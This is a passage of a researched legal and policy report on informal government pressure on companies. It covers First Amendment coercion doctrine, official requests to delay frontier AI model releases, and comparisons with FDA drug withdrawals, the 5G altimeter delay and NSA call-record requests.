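Courts can find a threat even when an official never states one. The Second Circuit's opinion in *NRA v. Vullo* (2025), issued after the case returned to that court, reviewed an older dispute over a church's billboard. A New York City borough president had written to the billboard company on official letterhead, invoked his office, told the company to contact his legal counsel, and noted how much money it made from billboards in the borough. He never mentioned enforcement, but the court still found an implicit threat. An official who asks for a delay and mentions in passing how much the developer earns from federal contracts is doing much the same thing.

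The clearest recent ruling is *Rosado v. Bondi*, which a federal court in Illinois decided in April 2026. Attorney General Pam Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had pressed Facebook to remove a group, and Apple to remove apps, that people used to share sightings of immigration agents. Bondi publicly described "demanding" that Apple remove one app, and both officials talked about prosecutions. These remarks did not directly threaten the companies, but the judge found that such "thinly veiled threats" made the plaintiffs likely to win. Goldman (2026), in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, calls it a textbook case. Most officials are more discreet than Bondi and Noem were, and Goldman wonders whether the result would have been different if the two had simply thanked the companies for their help.

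#### One request, made in two ways

Suppose the government wants a developer to delay a model's release by two weeks. In one version, testers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, write to the developer's security team with results showing a safeguard bypass. They explain why a fix might take two weeks and add that the company may decline without consequences. In the other version, the commerce secretary calls the chief executive the night before launch. He offers no findings but says he would hate to see the company go through what Anthropic did in June.

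| Factor | Technical office's note | Cabinet member's call |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | A recommendation with reasons | A warning without reasons |
| Official's power | Little of its own, though its parent department controls export licenses | Can impose a license requirement on the company |
| Perceived threat | Unlikely, if the engineers debate the findings on their merits | Likely, especially if the company's own notes record alarm |
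| Consequences | Expressly ruled out | Implied by the reference to Anthropic |

The note is almost certainly lawful. Its last sentence has a precedent in CISA's messages to social media platforms, which typically stated that the agency would take no action, "favorable or unfavorable", based on what the platforms decided. The call looks like coercion on all four factors. But it would violate the First Amendment only if the secretary aimed to punish or suppress speech, and he would presumably say he was trying to stop hackers.

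OpenAI's GPT-5.6 request falls somewhere between these versions, but it's hard to say where, because several facts remain unknown:

- the exact words of the two White House offices, and whether they put anything in writing
- whether any official mentioned export controls, contracts or the treatment of future models
- what Lutnick said to Altman, which news accounts describe differently
- whether OpenAI agreed because the security concerns convinced it or because it feared an order like Anthropic's.

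OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing its records, but it has little reason to while it needs the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

### Is releasing a model speech?

Mark and Scher discuss this question in detail in *Governing AI R&D* (2025). They favor government approval of dangerous models, so they have some interest in finding that the First Amendment permits it, but they also present the opposing arguments.

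One analysis considers the parts of a model separately. The First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, because people write them in ordinary programming languages and discuss them with other people. The case for protecting weights is weaker, because they are billions of numbers that serve as instructions to a machine, and people don't read them to learn what the developer thinks.

This distinction draws on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an export license before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. In the 1990s a trial court and then an appeals panel sided with him on source code, which programmers read. The panel did not extend First Amendment protection to object code, which machines run. The decision does not bind other courts. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) and *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001),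 two other appeals courts also treated code as expressive but held that the government has more room to regulate what the code does.

The better argument for protection concerns the model's output. People use chatbots to write essays, arguments and political leaflets, and delaying a model denies them a tool for speaking. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court protected corporate spending that amplifies political speech, and Mark and Scher think similar reasoning could cover a person who speaks through a model. Readers have rights too. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh points out that the Court has protected Americans' access to foreign propaganda because of its value to the listener, whoever wrote it. On that reasoning, a delay could raise a First Amendment problem even if the model has no rights.

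The law professor Peter Salib argues instead that AI outputs are not protected speech at all. Unlike corporations and unions, a model is not made up of people with rights of their own. Mark and Scher take a middle position, in which the law protects a person's speech through a model but does not treat the model as a speaker. Much of what worried officials in 2026 was also not speech in any ordinary sense. A model that breaks into a network produces text along the way, but the network's owner experiences it as a break-in.

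A developer probably has a weaker claim to release a model on a given date than a publisher has to release a book. The claim seems weakest when officials object to a hacking capability, and much stronger when they object to the model's political answers. A court reviewing a rule that restricts particular topics applies "strict scrutiny", under which the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. The government faces an easier test for rules that apply regardless of content. Safety tests could fall into either category, because a filter for bioweapon instructions has to examine the text.

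If a court did treat release as speech, the informal system of 2026 would be hard to defend. A government that licenses speech must generally have clear standards, decide promptly, allow judicial review and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. The June requests came with no published standard, no deadline and no appeal, much like Rhode Island's letters. Mark and Scher expect that courts would uphold a licensing statute with these safeguards. A formal law may therefore be easier for the government to defend in court than an informal request, even though the law would restrict developers more openly.

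### Why a developer may have no remedy

One obstacle is proving that government pressure caused the company's decision. In *Rosado* the plaintiffs could show that Facebook and Apple had reviewed and accepted the material, that both reversed themselves right after officials contacted them, and that the officials then took credit. OpenAI would have a harder time because it had expected to stagger the GPT-5.6 release and publicly gave its own safety reasons for doing so. Government lawyers would certainly quote those reasons. But a developer that sues over its own delay is better placed than the social media users in *Murthy*, because it can testify about why it waited. Customers who lost access would be in much the same position as those users.

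Timing also makes an injunction difficult. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days, and few lawsuits move that fast. Once the restriction had ended, OpenAI would have needed to show a real risk of another one. It could have pointed to the official who said in June that every model at the level of Mythos must go through the administration. Even a plaintiff who wins might not recover what it lost. Goldman notes that the *Rosado* court could restrain the officials but could not make Apple or Facebook restore the material.

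A developer might instead sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies ordinarily use to challenge agencies. This avoids the speech question, but the developer must show "final agency action", which the Supreme Court defined in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) as an action that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. A request that the company can legally refuse has no such consequences, almost by definition. Anthropic met this problem in its suit over the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label. According to the Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals*, Judge Rita Lin rejected the company's claims under the Act against agencies whose actions had been only tentative.

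A developer also can't count on winning damages. The NRA won unanimously in the Supreme Court, but the Second Circuit then granted Vullo qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. The earlier cases involved pressure on speakers or those who carry their speech, whereas Vullo had pressured the NRA's insurers. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. A developer that receives a request directly might avoid this problem if a court accepts that it is a speaker. But in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court also refused to allow damages suits against federal officials for First Amendment retaliation.

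#### Retaliation is easier to prove

The Second Circuit distinguishes coercion, which comes before the speech, from retaliation, which comes after it. To prove retaliation, a company must show that its speech was protected and was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can then defend itself by showing that it would have taken the same action anyway.

The big advantage of a retaliation claim for a developer is that the protected speech can be its own public criticism, so nobody has to decide whether a model is speech. Anthropic won this way in August 2026, when Judge Lin held in *Anthropic v. DOW* that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it due process. She found the government's claimed fear of sabotage hard to believe, partly because the Pentagon had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after the actions the company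 had challenged. The government said it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

It is less clear whether the June directive on Fable 5 was also retaliation. Brown, in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model*, thought it looked like payback and found it odd that officials considered the model too dangerous for citizens of allied countries but safe enough for Americans. The day after the directive, Hegseth boasted on X that he had thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. However, Amazon had warned the government about a safeguard bypass, and the government would surely argue that it would have acted on this warning whatever it thought of Anthropic. Anthropic did not accuse the government of retaliation over the directive.

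Congress could make such suits easier. Senators Ron Wyden and Ted Cruz have proposed the JAWBONE Act, which Brown describes as an attempt to curb indirect government censorship on social media, television and AI systems.

### Should agencies regulate by threat?

Legal scholars were debating informal government threats long before frontier AI. The best-known defense of them is *Agency Threats* (2011), by Columbia professor Tim Wu. Wu argues that informal threats can be better than both formal rules and no rules when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear. A formal rule takes years to write and may lock in a mistaken guess about where the technology is going. An agency can issue a warning quickly and drop it when circumstances change. Wu sees threats as a tool for periods of high uncertainty, not as a general substitute for law.

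Lars Noah had already set out much of the opposing case in *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997). He defines arm-twisting as an agency's threat to impose a sanction, or its withholding of a benefit, to obtain "voluntary" compliance with something it could not directly require. Companies that depend on the agency for other approvals rarely fight, so courts seldom decide whether it has exceeded its powers. Jerry Brito replied to Wu directly in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014), arguing that threats let agencies avoid the procedures and judicial review that make them accountable. In *Against Jawboning* (2015), Derek Bambauer applied similar concerns to internet companies, which he considers especially vulnerable because they carry other people's speech and often have little reason to defend any particular piece of it.

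Wu's description of a fast-changing industry fits frontier AI well. A rule about hacking capabilities proposed in early 2026 would have been out of date before the comment period closed. But his argument works best when an agency could eventually turn its warning into a rule, and issues the warning publicly so that others can dispute it. The two White House offices had no power to make such a rule, and the public learned of their request through leaks. Their request is much closer to what Noah and Bambauer object to. A written request from a technical agency, with reasons that the public eventually sees, would keep most of the speed that Wu values and answer at least part of the objection about accountability.

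### The legal risks of saying yes

Agreeing to a request also carries legal risks. A developer may have promised customers a model by a certain date, or continued access to an existing one. Commercial contracts often excuse a failure caused by a government order, but an informal request is not an order. The more emphatically officials describe the request as voluntary, the harder it is for the developer to tell a customer that it had no choice. Delaying a model before the company has announced or sold anything is much safer in this respect than withdrawing one.

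Investors are probably a smaller problem, as long as the company is honest with them. American courts generally defer to directors who make an informed decision in good faith, and a two-week delay to fix a security flaw is easy to defend. But securities law prohibits misleading statements about important facts, including in private share sales. A company that blames "engineering work" for a delay that an official requested could face a fraud claim, even if the delay itself was reasonable.

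Competition law poses the most serious risk if several developers wait together. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who agree not to release products before a certain date are fairly clearly restricting output. An official's encouragement does not give them immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known of and approved their program to prop up prices. The Supreme Court answered that only Congress could authorize an exemption, not officials who "winked at" the program.

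Each developer can reduce this risk by dealing with the government separately, deciding for itself, and not discussing launch dates with rivals. It should also be wary of an official who carries assurances between companies ("they'll wait if you will"), because a court may infer an agreement even if the competitors never spoke to each other. Companies may lobby the government together for a common rule, which antitrust law generally protects. If the government wants a joint delay, it can use the Defense Production Act, which provides a defense against antitrust claims for voluntary agreements that officials have formally approved under its procedures. If officials ask rivals to wait together without using those procedures, the companies face the antitrust risk without that defense.

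## What happened when drug makers were asked to stop shipments?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, has far more experience making informal requests than the White House offices that approached OpenAI. In July 2025 it asked the drug maker Sarepta Therapeutics to stop shipping Elevidys, a gene therapy that was the company's largest source of revenue. Sarepta refused on a Friday and agreed the following Monday. A week later, the FDA recommended that the company resume shipping to patients who could walk.

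### Why the FDA asks before it orders

To withdraw a drug's approval against the maker's wishes, the FDA normally has to notify the maker of its reasons and offer a hearing. The maker can present evidence at the hearing and challenge the result in court. This process can take months or years, according to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025). The agency therefore usually makes an informal request instead, and companies almost always comply. When the FDA announced in February 2020 that it had asked Eisai to withdraw the weight-loss drug Belviq over a possible cancer risk, Eisai had already agreed.

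A public request also puts pressure on the company before it has answered. Hospitals may stop using the drug, insurers have a reason to question claims, and investors sell their shares. If the company refuses, it may keep the legal right to sell the drug but find that few doctors still want to prescribe it.

The FDA can act faster on biological products, which include vaccines and gene therapies. It can suspend a license immediately if it finds a danger to health, as it did with Valneva's chikungunya vaccine in August 2025. Elevidys is also a biological product, so Sarepta's legal position was probably weaker than talk of a years-long process suggests.

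### Elevidys, day by day

Elevidys is a one-time treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles and kills them early. It uses an engineered virus to carry a replacement gene into the muscles. The treatment costs $3.2 million, according to Reuters (2025). In July 2025 it had full approval for patients aged four and over who could still walk. For those who could not, it had only accelerated approval, which depended on a further trial confirming that it helped them. Some FDA scientists had doubted that it worked.

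Two teenage boys had died of acute liver failure after taking Elevidys, and Sarepta reported the deaths in March and June. Neither boy could walk independently. After the second death, Sarepta stopped shipping the drug for such patients but kept selling it for those who could walk. Then a 51-year-old man died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, for a different muscular dystrophy. That therapy uses the same virus as Elevidys, but a different dose and manufacturing process.

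The dispute then went as follows (times are Eastern):

- Wednesday, July 16. Sarepta announced that Elevidys would carry a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, about liver injury, and that it would lay off about 500 employees. Its executives claimed that the warning would settle the agency's concerns about patients who could walk. They did not mention the third death, which they had reported to the FDA on July 3, as BioPharma Dive recounts.
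- Thursday, July 17. BioCentury, a trade publication, reported the death in the evening.
- Friday, July 18. Sarepta's chief executive, Doug Ingram, told analysts that the death was "neither material nor relevant" to Wednesday's news. A few hours later Satija (2025), in *Exclusive-US FDA to request Sarepta to stop all shipments of gene therapy*, reported the FDA's plan from an unnamed source. The "informal request" itself arrived shortly after 2:30 p.m., according to Sarepta (2025), which had first heard of it from the media. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, told Bloomberg the same day that the agency was considering taking Elevidys off the market. By evening Sarepta had refused, citing "no new or changed safety signals" in patients who could walk. The FDA announced the refusal, put Sarepta's trials for the other disease on hold, and revoked a designation meant to speed up new treatments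 using the same virus.
- Monday, July 21. Children's Hospital Los Angeles said it had stopped using Elevidys as of Friday, citing the FDA's actions. At 7:40 p.m. Sarepta announced that it would pause all US shipments from the close of business on Tuesday.
- Friday, July 25. The FDA announced that it was investigating the death on June 7 of an eight-year-old boy who had received Elevidys. Sarepta replied within two hours that it had reported the case on June 18 and that the death was unrelated to the drug.
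- Monday, July 28. The FDA agreed that the boy's death, in Brazil, was unrelated. It recommended that Sarepta resume shipping for patients who could walk, according to Sarepta.

Sarepta cited no new safety finding when it changed its mind on July 21. The company quotes Ingram as saying it had become obvious that keeping a productive relationship with the FDA "required this temporary suspension". Sarepta was still negotiating the Elevidys label, and it sold three other Duchenne drugs whose benefits it had yet to confirm to the agency. An official did not need to tell the company that a long dispute might affect the label negotiations and those three drugs.

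The FDA may not have been the only source of pressure. Fierce Pharma's *Sarepta, bowing to FDA pressure, pauses shipments of Duchenne gene therapy Elevidys* points to the Los Angeles hospital, one of the largest users of the drug. Beasley says more than 70 hospitals could give Elevidys. If several more had followed the Los Angeles hospital, Sarepta's refusal to stop shipments would have had little practical effect.

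### What the data supported and what the pressure achieved

The safety data supported strong action for patients who could not walk. Both boys who had died of liver failure after taking Elevidys were in this group. But Sarepta had stopped shipments for these patients in June, and had agreed to the boxed warning two days before the FDA's request. A committee of specialists was also proposing to add sirolimus, another immune-suppressing drug, to make treatment safer for them, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *Sarepta Therapeutics Announces Update on ELEVIDYS Label, Company Restructuring* (2025).

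The request therefore mainly affected patients who could walk, and the evidence of danger to them was much weaker, since none of the three patients who died could walk. The FDA argued that all three cases involved the same virus. This was a reasonable concern, since liver damage is a known risk of large doses of such viruses, and a rare side effect can take a while to appear in a small group of patients. But the FDA had known about the third death for more than two weeks, and acted the day after the press reported it. Perhaps it needed the time to investigate, though the publicity seems to have mattered too.

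The reversal is even harder to explain by the data. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys, backing Duchenne gene therapy again* calls it "a head-scratcher from a scientific perspective", because the FDA's announcement said the drug had not caused the Brazilian boy's death but did not address the three deaths behind the original request. Patients and their families had objected strongly to the pause, and public pressure seems to have worked about as well on the FDA as the FDA's pressure had on Sarepta. The agency said it would keep listening to patients and families. Vinay Prasad, the official in charge of gene therapies, left the FDA the day after the announcement and was back within two weeks.

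For about six days, the pressure on Sarepta stopped shipments for patients who could walk. The lasting changes came in November, when the FDA used its statutory powers. After sending Sarepta a formal notification letter, the agency removed patients who cannot walk from the approved uses and approved a label that carries the boxed warning and advises weekly liver tests for at least three months after treatment (FDA, 2025). It also required Sarepta to study liver injury in about 200 patients and follow them for at least a year.

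Sarepta's judgment about patients who can walk held up fairly well, in that the FDA let them keep access to the drug. But the company did not prove the drug safe for them. The warning applies to them too, and the FDA ordered a new study, which suggests it did not yet know how large the risk was.

#### What the pause cost

The pause postponed infusions for boys who could walk. Sarepta acknowledged in a letter to families that some already had treatment scheduled. A week's delay is short for a one-time therapy, but the disease is irreversible, and on July 21 nobody could tell the families how long they would wait. If the FDA's worry had been correct, though, even a short pause could have saved a life.

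Sarepta's shares fell more than 35 percent on July 18, to $14.07, and another 5 percent on the following Monday. When the FDA changed course on July 28, they rose 47.6 percent in after-hours trading, having already gained 16.2 percent during the day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Sarepta Therapeutics Stock Surged Nearly 48% In After-Hours Trading Today* (2025). The FDA's request does not account for the whole fall, because investors had also just learned that executives had kept quiet about a death. The shares had begun the year above $100 and were already down to about $22 the day before the request.

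The loss of patients who cannot walk hurt sales far more than the brief pause did. Elevidys brought in $131.5 million in the third quarter of 2025, $49.5 million less than a year earlier, and Sarepta attributed the drop to its own June decision to stop shipping to those patients. Sales had fallen to $98.1 million by the second quarter of 2026, which Sarepta (2026) blamed mainly on the narrower label. Ingram retired that July, after the company had lost most of its market value over two years (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

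### Opana ER and Makena

Endo cooperated in 2017 when the FDA asked it to take its opioid painkiller Opana ER off the market. The company had reformulated the pill to make it harder to crush and snort, but many people who misused it began to inject it instead, which spread HIV to about 200 people in a rural Indiana county. In March 2017 the FDA's outside advisers voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. The agency made its request on June 8 and said it would begin formal withdrawal if Endo refused.

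Endo agreed on July 6 but maintained that the drug was safe and effective when used as intended. It gave up a product with sales of about $159 million in 2016. Pain patients had to switch medicines, but they had many to choose from, including generic copies of the older Opana ER. Those copies were easier to crush and snort, so the safety gain from removing the newer pill was probably smaller than the FDA implied in its announcement.

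The makers of Makena insisted on the formal process. Makena, a weekly injection to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011 based on one fairly small trial. In a second trial, with about 1,700 women, it neither reduced premature births nor improved the babies' health. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in October 2020. AMAG, which then owned Makena, asked for a hearing, and Covis Pharma kept contesting the withdrawal after buying AMAG.

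The makers had a reasonable argument for keeping the drug available to high-risk patients, who had no approved alternative, while they gathered more data. Most of the women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth than the women in the first. The hearing took place in October 2022, two years after the FDA proposed withdrawal, and the advisers voted 14 to 1 in favor of it. Covis then offered to wind down sales gradually, but in April 2023 the FDA withdrew the approval immediately.

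For those 30 months, doctors could keep prescribing a drug that had failed its larger trial. Pregnant women received weekly injections, paid for by insurers, that probably had no benefit and could cause side effects, including blood clots. The makers kept their revenue, though they had to pay to contest the withdrawal. But the process gave the public a full hearing of the evidence and a reasoned decision, which the Elevidys episode never produced. Congress had meanwhile decided that the procedure was too slow, and in December 2022 it gave the FDA a quicker way to withdraw accelerated approvals.

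| | Opana ER | Makena | Elevidys, for patients who can walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence when the FDA acted | Data on injection; advisers' vote of 18 to 8 | A large trial that found no benefit | Three deaths, all among patients who could not walk |
| Company's answer | Agreed in four weeks | Demanded a hearing | Refused, then agreed in three days |
| Outcome | Off the market | Off the market after 30 months | Shipments resumed after about six days |
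| Main cost to patients | Changing painkillers | Injections that probably did nothing | Postponed treatment for an irreversible disease |
| Main cost to the firm | About $159 million in yearly sales | A long legal fight, while sales continued | A damaged relationship and a volatile share price |

The FDA's position held up better in the two cases where outside advisers had seen the evidence before the agency acted (advisers had also voted 9 to 7 against Makena in 2019). Three cases are too few to prove much, and all three are unusual. Because most companies comply quickly, the public rarely learns whether a request was justified.

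### How far the comparison with AI holds

The pressure worked on Sarepta much as it did on OpenAI. Each company expected to need the same officials again soon, Sarepta for its label and OpenAI for its next model, so a polite request was enough. The drug cases are less useful for deciding whether an AI developer should agree, because the FDA usually has three things that officials lacked in June 2026.

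The FDA and Sarepta disagreed about what three deaths meant, but both had medical records and knew which treatment each patient had received. In the Fable 5 dispute, by Anthropic's account, officials offered only verbal evidence of a safeguard bypass. Nobody publicly identified a victim, and the victim of a hack may never learn which model the attacker used. But engineers can rerun a bypass in an afternoon, whereas the second trial of the drug Makena took about nine years. A dispute over a model could therefore be resolved much faster than one over a drug, provided officials show the developer what they found.

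The FDA also acts under a statute, so Makena's makers could refuse its request knowing they would get a notice, a hearing and a decision with reasons. OpenAI had no hearing it could demand, and the government responded to Anthropic's reluctance with a binding order within hours. An AI developer that wants to follow the example of Makena's makers would first have to persuade the government to create a similar procedure.

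Finally, drug regulators can usually tell who is at risk. The FDA could separate patients who could walk from those who couldn't, which gave both sides an obvious compromise. An AI developer can restrict a model to selected customers or filter certain requests, but malicious users don't identify themselves. Patients also accept a drug's dangers in the hope of getting better, while the owner of a hacked network never agreed to the risk. If the danger is real, the case for waiting is therefore stronger for a model than for most drugs.

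The effect of a halt also depends on whether substitutes exist. Elevidys was the only approved gene therapy for Duchenne, so stopping shipments made that kind of treatment unavailable. Opana ER had substitutes, and a frontier model often has a rival of similar ability. When it does, a delay harms users less but also protects the public less.

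## What happened when telephone companies were asked to wait or to help?

On Sunday, January 2, 2022, AT&T and Verizon refused a government request to delay their new 5G wireless service. They agreed to it the next day. Sarepta later changed its mind almost as quickly, but the phone companies had made a counteroffer when they refused, and the final deal included part of it. Two decades earlier, the government had asked phone companies for their customers' call records. Qwest reportedly refused, others cooperated, and customers sued.

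### How 5G could interfere with an altimeter

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by timing a radio signal's trip to the ground and back, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Concerns Regarding the Rollout of 5G Wireless Telecommunications Networks*. Pilots depend on it most when they can't see the runway. On many airliners it also supplies data to the automatic throttle, the brakes and the collision warnings. In 2009 a faulty altimeter caused a Turkish Airlines jet to cut engine power automatically on the approach to Amsterdam, and nine people died, though 5G played no part in that crash.

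The returning echo is very faint. Altimeters receive it between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz, and until 2020 the neighboring frequencies, known as the C-band, carried mostly weak satellite signals, so manufacturers had little reason to build altimeters that could filter out strong signals there. 5G towers are much more powerful, and the FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) describes two ways they can interfere with altimeters. A strong signal on a nearby frequency can drown out the echo in a poorly filtered receiver, or a tower can leak a little energy into the altimeter's own frequencies. The altimeter may then show no height or a wrong one, which is more dangerous because the pilot may not notice the error in time.

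### Why the two regulators disagreed

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates radio frequencies, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, put the burden of proof on different people. In February 2020 the FCC decided that a 220-megahertz gap between 5G and the altimeters was enough protection, and that the aviation industry should fix any equipment that still had problems. The FAA restricts flights until somebody proves them safe, and aviation engineers want critical equipment to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. The FCC could therefore permit 5G and the FAA could ground planes based on the same incomplete evidence.

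The evidence was incomplete. A laboratory study in 2019 found that all seven altimeters it tested were susceptible to interference. In October 2020 RTCA, a nonprofit aviation research body, concluded that 5G posed "a major risk". Meredith Attwell Baker, head of the wireless trade group CTIA, called RTCA's study flawed. In *Finding the Right Frequency*, Baker (2022) told Congress that 38 countries were using these frequencies with no reported effect on altimeters. Aviation groups replied that power levels and other limits were different near foreign airports.

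Each side also accused the other of withholding data. *5G and Aviation Altimeters* (2025), from the mobile industry's international association, GSMA, still complained that RTCA had not given details of which altimeter models were in use and how widely. The complaint is fair, because without those details the phone companies could not easily check how many aircraft the study's findings applied to.

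On December 1, 2020, a week before the FCC was due to auction the frequencies, the FAA and the Transportation Department asked for a postponement in a letter to the Commerce Department office that handles spectrum disputes between agencies. The office's acting head, Adam Candeub, never forwarded the letter to the FCC. He told ProPublica that his staff had found serious errors in the RTCA study. But in emails ProPublica obtained, the office's senior spectrum official agreed with the study's approach. Asked whether to work on a submission to the FCC, the official replied, "I don't think we have a choice!" Candeub says the official later changed his mind. The office says it has no record of staff advising against forwarding the letter.

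The auction raised $81.2 billion, according to the FCC's *Auction 107*. Verizon paid $45.5 billion and AT&T $23.4 billion. The FCC arranged for the winners to pay satellite companies up to $14.7 billion to move off the frequencies quickly, but arranged nothing for altimeters. In 2026 the FAA estimated that a stricter upgrade of altimeters on all kinds of aircraft would cost about $4.5 billion, less than 6 percent of what the auction raised.

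### From the first delay to the launch

The FAA did not publicly warn of the danger until November 2, 2021, a month before the planned launch. It had been ready to act in August, but the White House discouraged it, according to ProPublica. Two days after the warning, AT&T and Verizon postponed the launch from December 5 to January 5. Later in November, they offered to limit their signals for six months, especially near airports, and certified the offer so that the FCC could enforce it.

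*AT&T, Verizon CEOs reject U.S. request for 5G deployment delay* (Shepardson, 2022) reports that on Friday, December 31, Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg and FAA head Stephen Dickson wrote to the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon, asking them to delay 5G deployment by up to two more weeks. They also wanted the FAA and the aviation industry to pick priority airports where nearby towers would stay off for longer.

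The chief executives refused on Sunday. According to Nextgov's *Verizon, AT&T Reject Government Request for 5G Delay* (2022), they called the plan an "irresponsible abdication of the operating control" they needed to run their networks. Instead, they offered to adopt France's airport exclusion zones until July 5. Fierce Network reports that this would cut the signal at least tenfold on the runway and the last mile of the approach.

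On Monday they accepted the two-week delay as well, and agreed to buffer zones around 50 airports. Neither Buttigieg, who had been talking to both chief executives, nor the FAA could order a phone company to switch off a tower. But the FAA could ground planes, and news reports were already warning that 5G might make them crash. Much of the pressure to agree came from the FAA's power to ground planes, because airlines and passengers would have blamed the phone companies for the disruption.

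Altimeter tests soon showed that the zones were too small. In Airlines for America's *Immediate Action to Address 5G Interference with National Aviation System* (2022), the heads of ten passenger and cargo airlines asked on January 17 for no 5G within about two miles of the affected runways and warned that "the nation's commerce will grind to a halt". The next day AT&T and Verizon agreed to leave more than 600 towers off, about a tenth of those planned for the first day. They launched on January 19.

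| Date of agreement | What the companies agreed to | When it was supposed to end |
|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2021 | Postpone the launch | January 5, 2022 |
| November 24, 2021 | Limit power, especially near airports | July 5, 2022 |
| January 3, 2022 | Postpone again; buffer zones at 50 airports | January 19 for the launch; July for the zones |
| January 18, 2022 | Keep towers off near 87 airports | July 5, 2022 |
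| June 17, 2022 | Looser limits, tailored to each airport | July 2023 |
| 2023 | Coordinated power limits, joined by 19 other license holders | January 1, 2028 |

### Did the delay make flying safer?

The six weeks of delay mainly produced information. The phone companies told the FAA the location and power of their transmitters, and manufacturers supplied test results for their altimeters. Without this information, none of the 88 most affected airports would have been open for low-visibility landings on January 5. By January 16 the FAA had cleared about 45 percent of the US commercial fleet for such landings at many of these airports, and by January 27 about 90 percent.

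There was at least one clear safety finding. During the second delay, experts found that interference could keep a Boeing 787's engines and brakes from switching to landing mode, so the plane might not stop on a wet or snowy runway. The FAA required crews to take extra precautions.

But the FAA would have barred the riskiest landings anyway, so an on-time launch would probably have led to mass cancellations rather than crashes. The companies had also known where their towers were for months. Dickson testified in *Finding the Right Frequency* that the FAA spent 2021 seeking the necessary data through other agencies and began dealing directly with the companies only during the delay. If the right engineers had met in 2020, most of the six weeks would have been unnecessary. The delay therefore seems to have mostly made up for poor coordination. Senators of both parties agreed about the cause,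 and Next TV's *Lawmakers Lay Into Agencies, Telecoms Over C-Band Aviation Interference Issues* reports that lawmakers called the result "ridiculous, embarrassing and inexcusable".

The restrictions after the launch did more for safety, because they gave airlines time to replace their altimeters or fit them with filters. Airlines started with the most vulnerable regional jets. Installing a filter kit usually took only a few hours. The whole US airline fleet was ready by the end of September 2023, according to the FAA's *5G and Aviation Safety*, and operators modified more than 7,500 aircraft.

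Later evidence suggests that the danger was real but gives little indication of its size. In test flights in 2022, the FAA measured 5G signals stronger than unmodified altimeters could tolerate, though it did not test how any altimeter responded. By August 2025 it had analyzed 625 reports of possible interference and found 118 in which it could rule out every other likely cause. Most of these involved wrong readings or false alerts. Nobody knows how many more there would have been if the towers had run at full power near unmodified planes.

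The two agencies handled the next block of frequencies much better, coordinating their rules and issuing them in the same week of July 2026 (FAA, 2026). Airlines must have new altimeters by December 30, 2030, one day before the new 5G signals may begin. Wireless license holders will fund rebates for the upgrades, and *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades* (Ryan, 2026) describes the proposed payments. The FAA's final *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) explains that, after what happened following the 2020 auction, bidders would have "little confidence" in their launch dates without such a rule. An improvised delay can thus cost the government money too, since companies will pay less for a license if they doubt they can use it.

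#### What the counteroffer achieved

AT&T and Verizon proposed the French zones, which helped shift the argument from whether to launch 5G to how far it should stay from runways. They still had to wait, but about 90 percent of the planned towers went live on January 19. Refusing outright would probably have ended worse for them, and simply agreeing would have let the aviation side decide which towers stayed off.

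However, officials treated the offer as a starting point. The number of protected airports rose from 50 to 87 and then to 114, although the zones shrank. In June 2022, AT&T looked forward to the "expiration of all such voluntary measures by next summer" (AT&T, 2022), but some limits will run until 2028.

The phone companies also had advantages that OpenAI lacked in June 2026. They held federal licenses, the FCC supported them, and they could remove much of the danger by switching off towers near runways. The danger from a model that finds software flaws isn't confined to particular places.

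### Qwest and the call records

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA secretly began collecting records of Americans' phone calls, which show who called whom and when, but not what they said. In May 2006, Leslie Cauley reported in *NSA has massive database of Americans' phone calls* (USA Today) that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had supplied such records and that Qwest, a phone company in the western states, had refused. Verizon and BellSouth denied it, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that they had contracted to provide bulk records.

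According to Cauley's unnamed sources, Qwest's lawyers suggested that the NSA go to the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, or get a letter of authorization from the attorney general's office. The NSA declined to do either, and hinted that Qwest's reluctance might affect its chances of future classified work. Courts look for this sort of remark in coercion cases.

The other main source is Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive until June 2002, and some parts of the story rest on his account:

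- In a statement through his lawyer in May 2006, Nacchio said that the government approached Qwest in the fall of 2001. He asked whether it had a warrant or other legal process, learned that it had none and did not want to seek any, and told his staff to refuse. He said the requests continued until he left.
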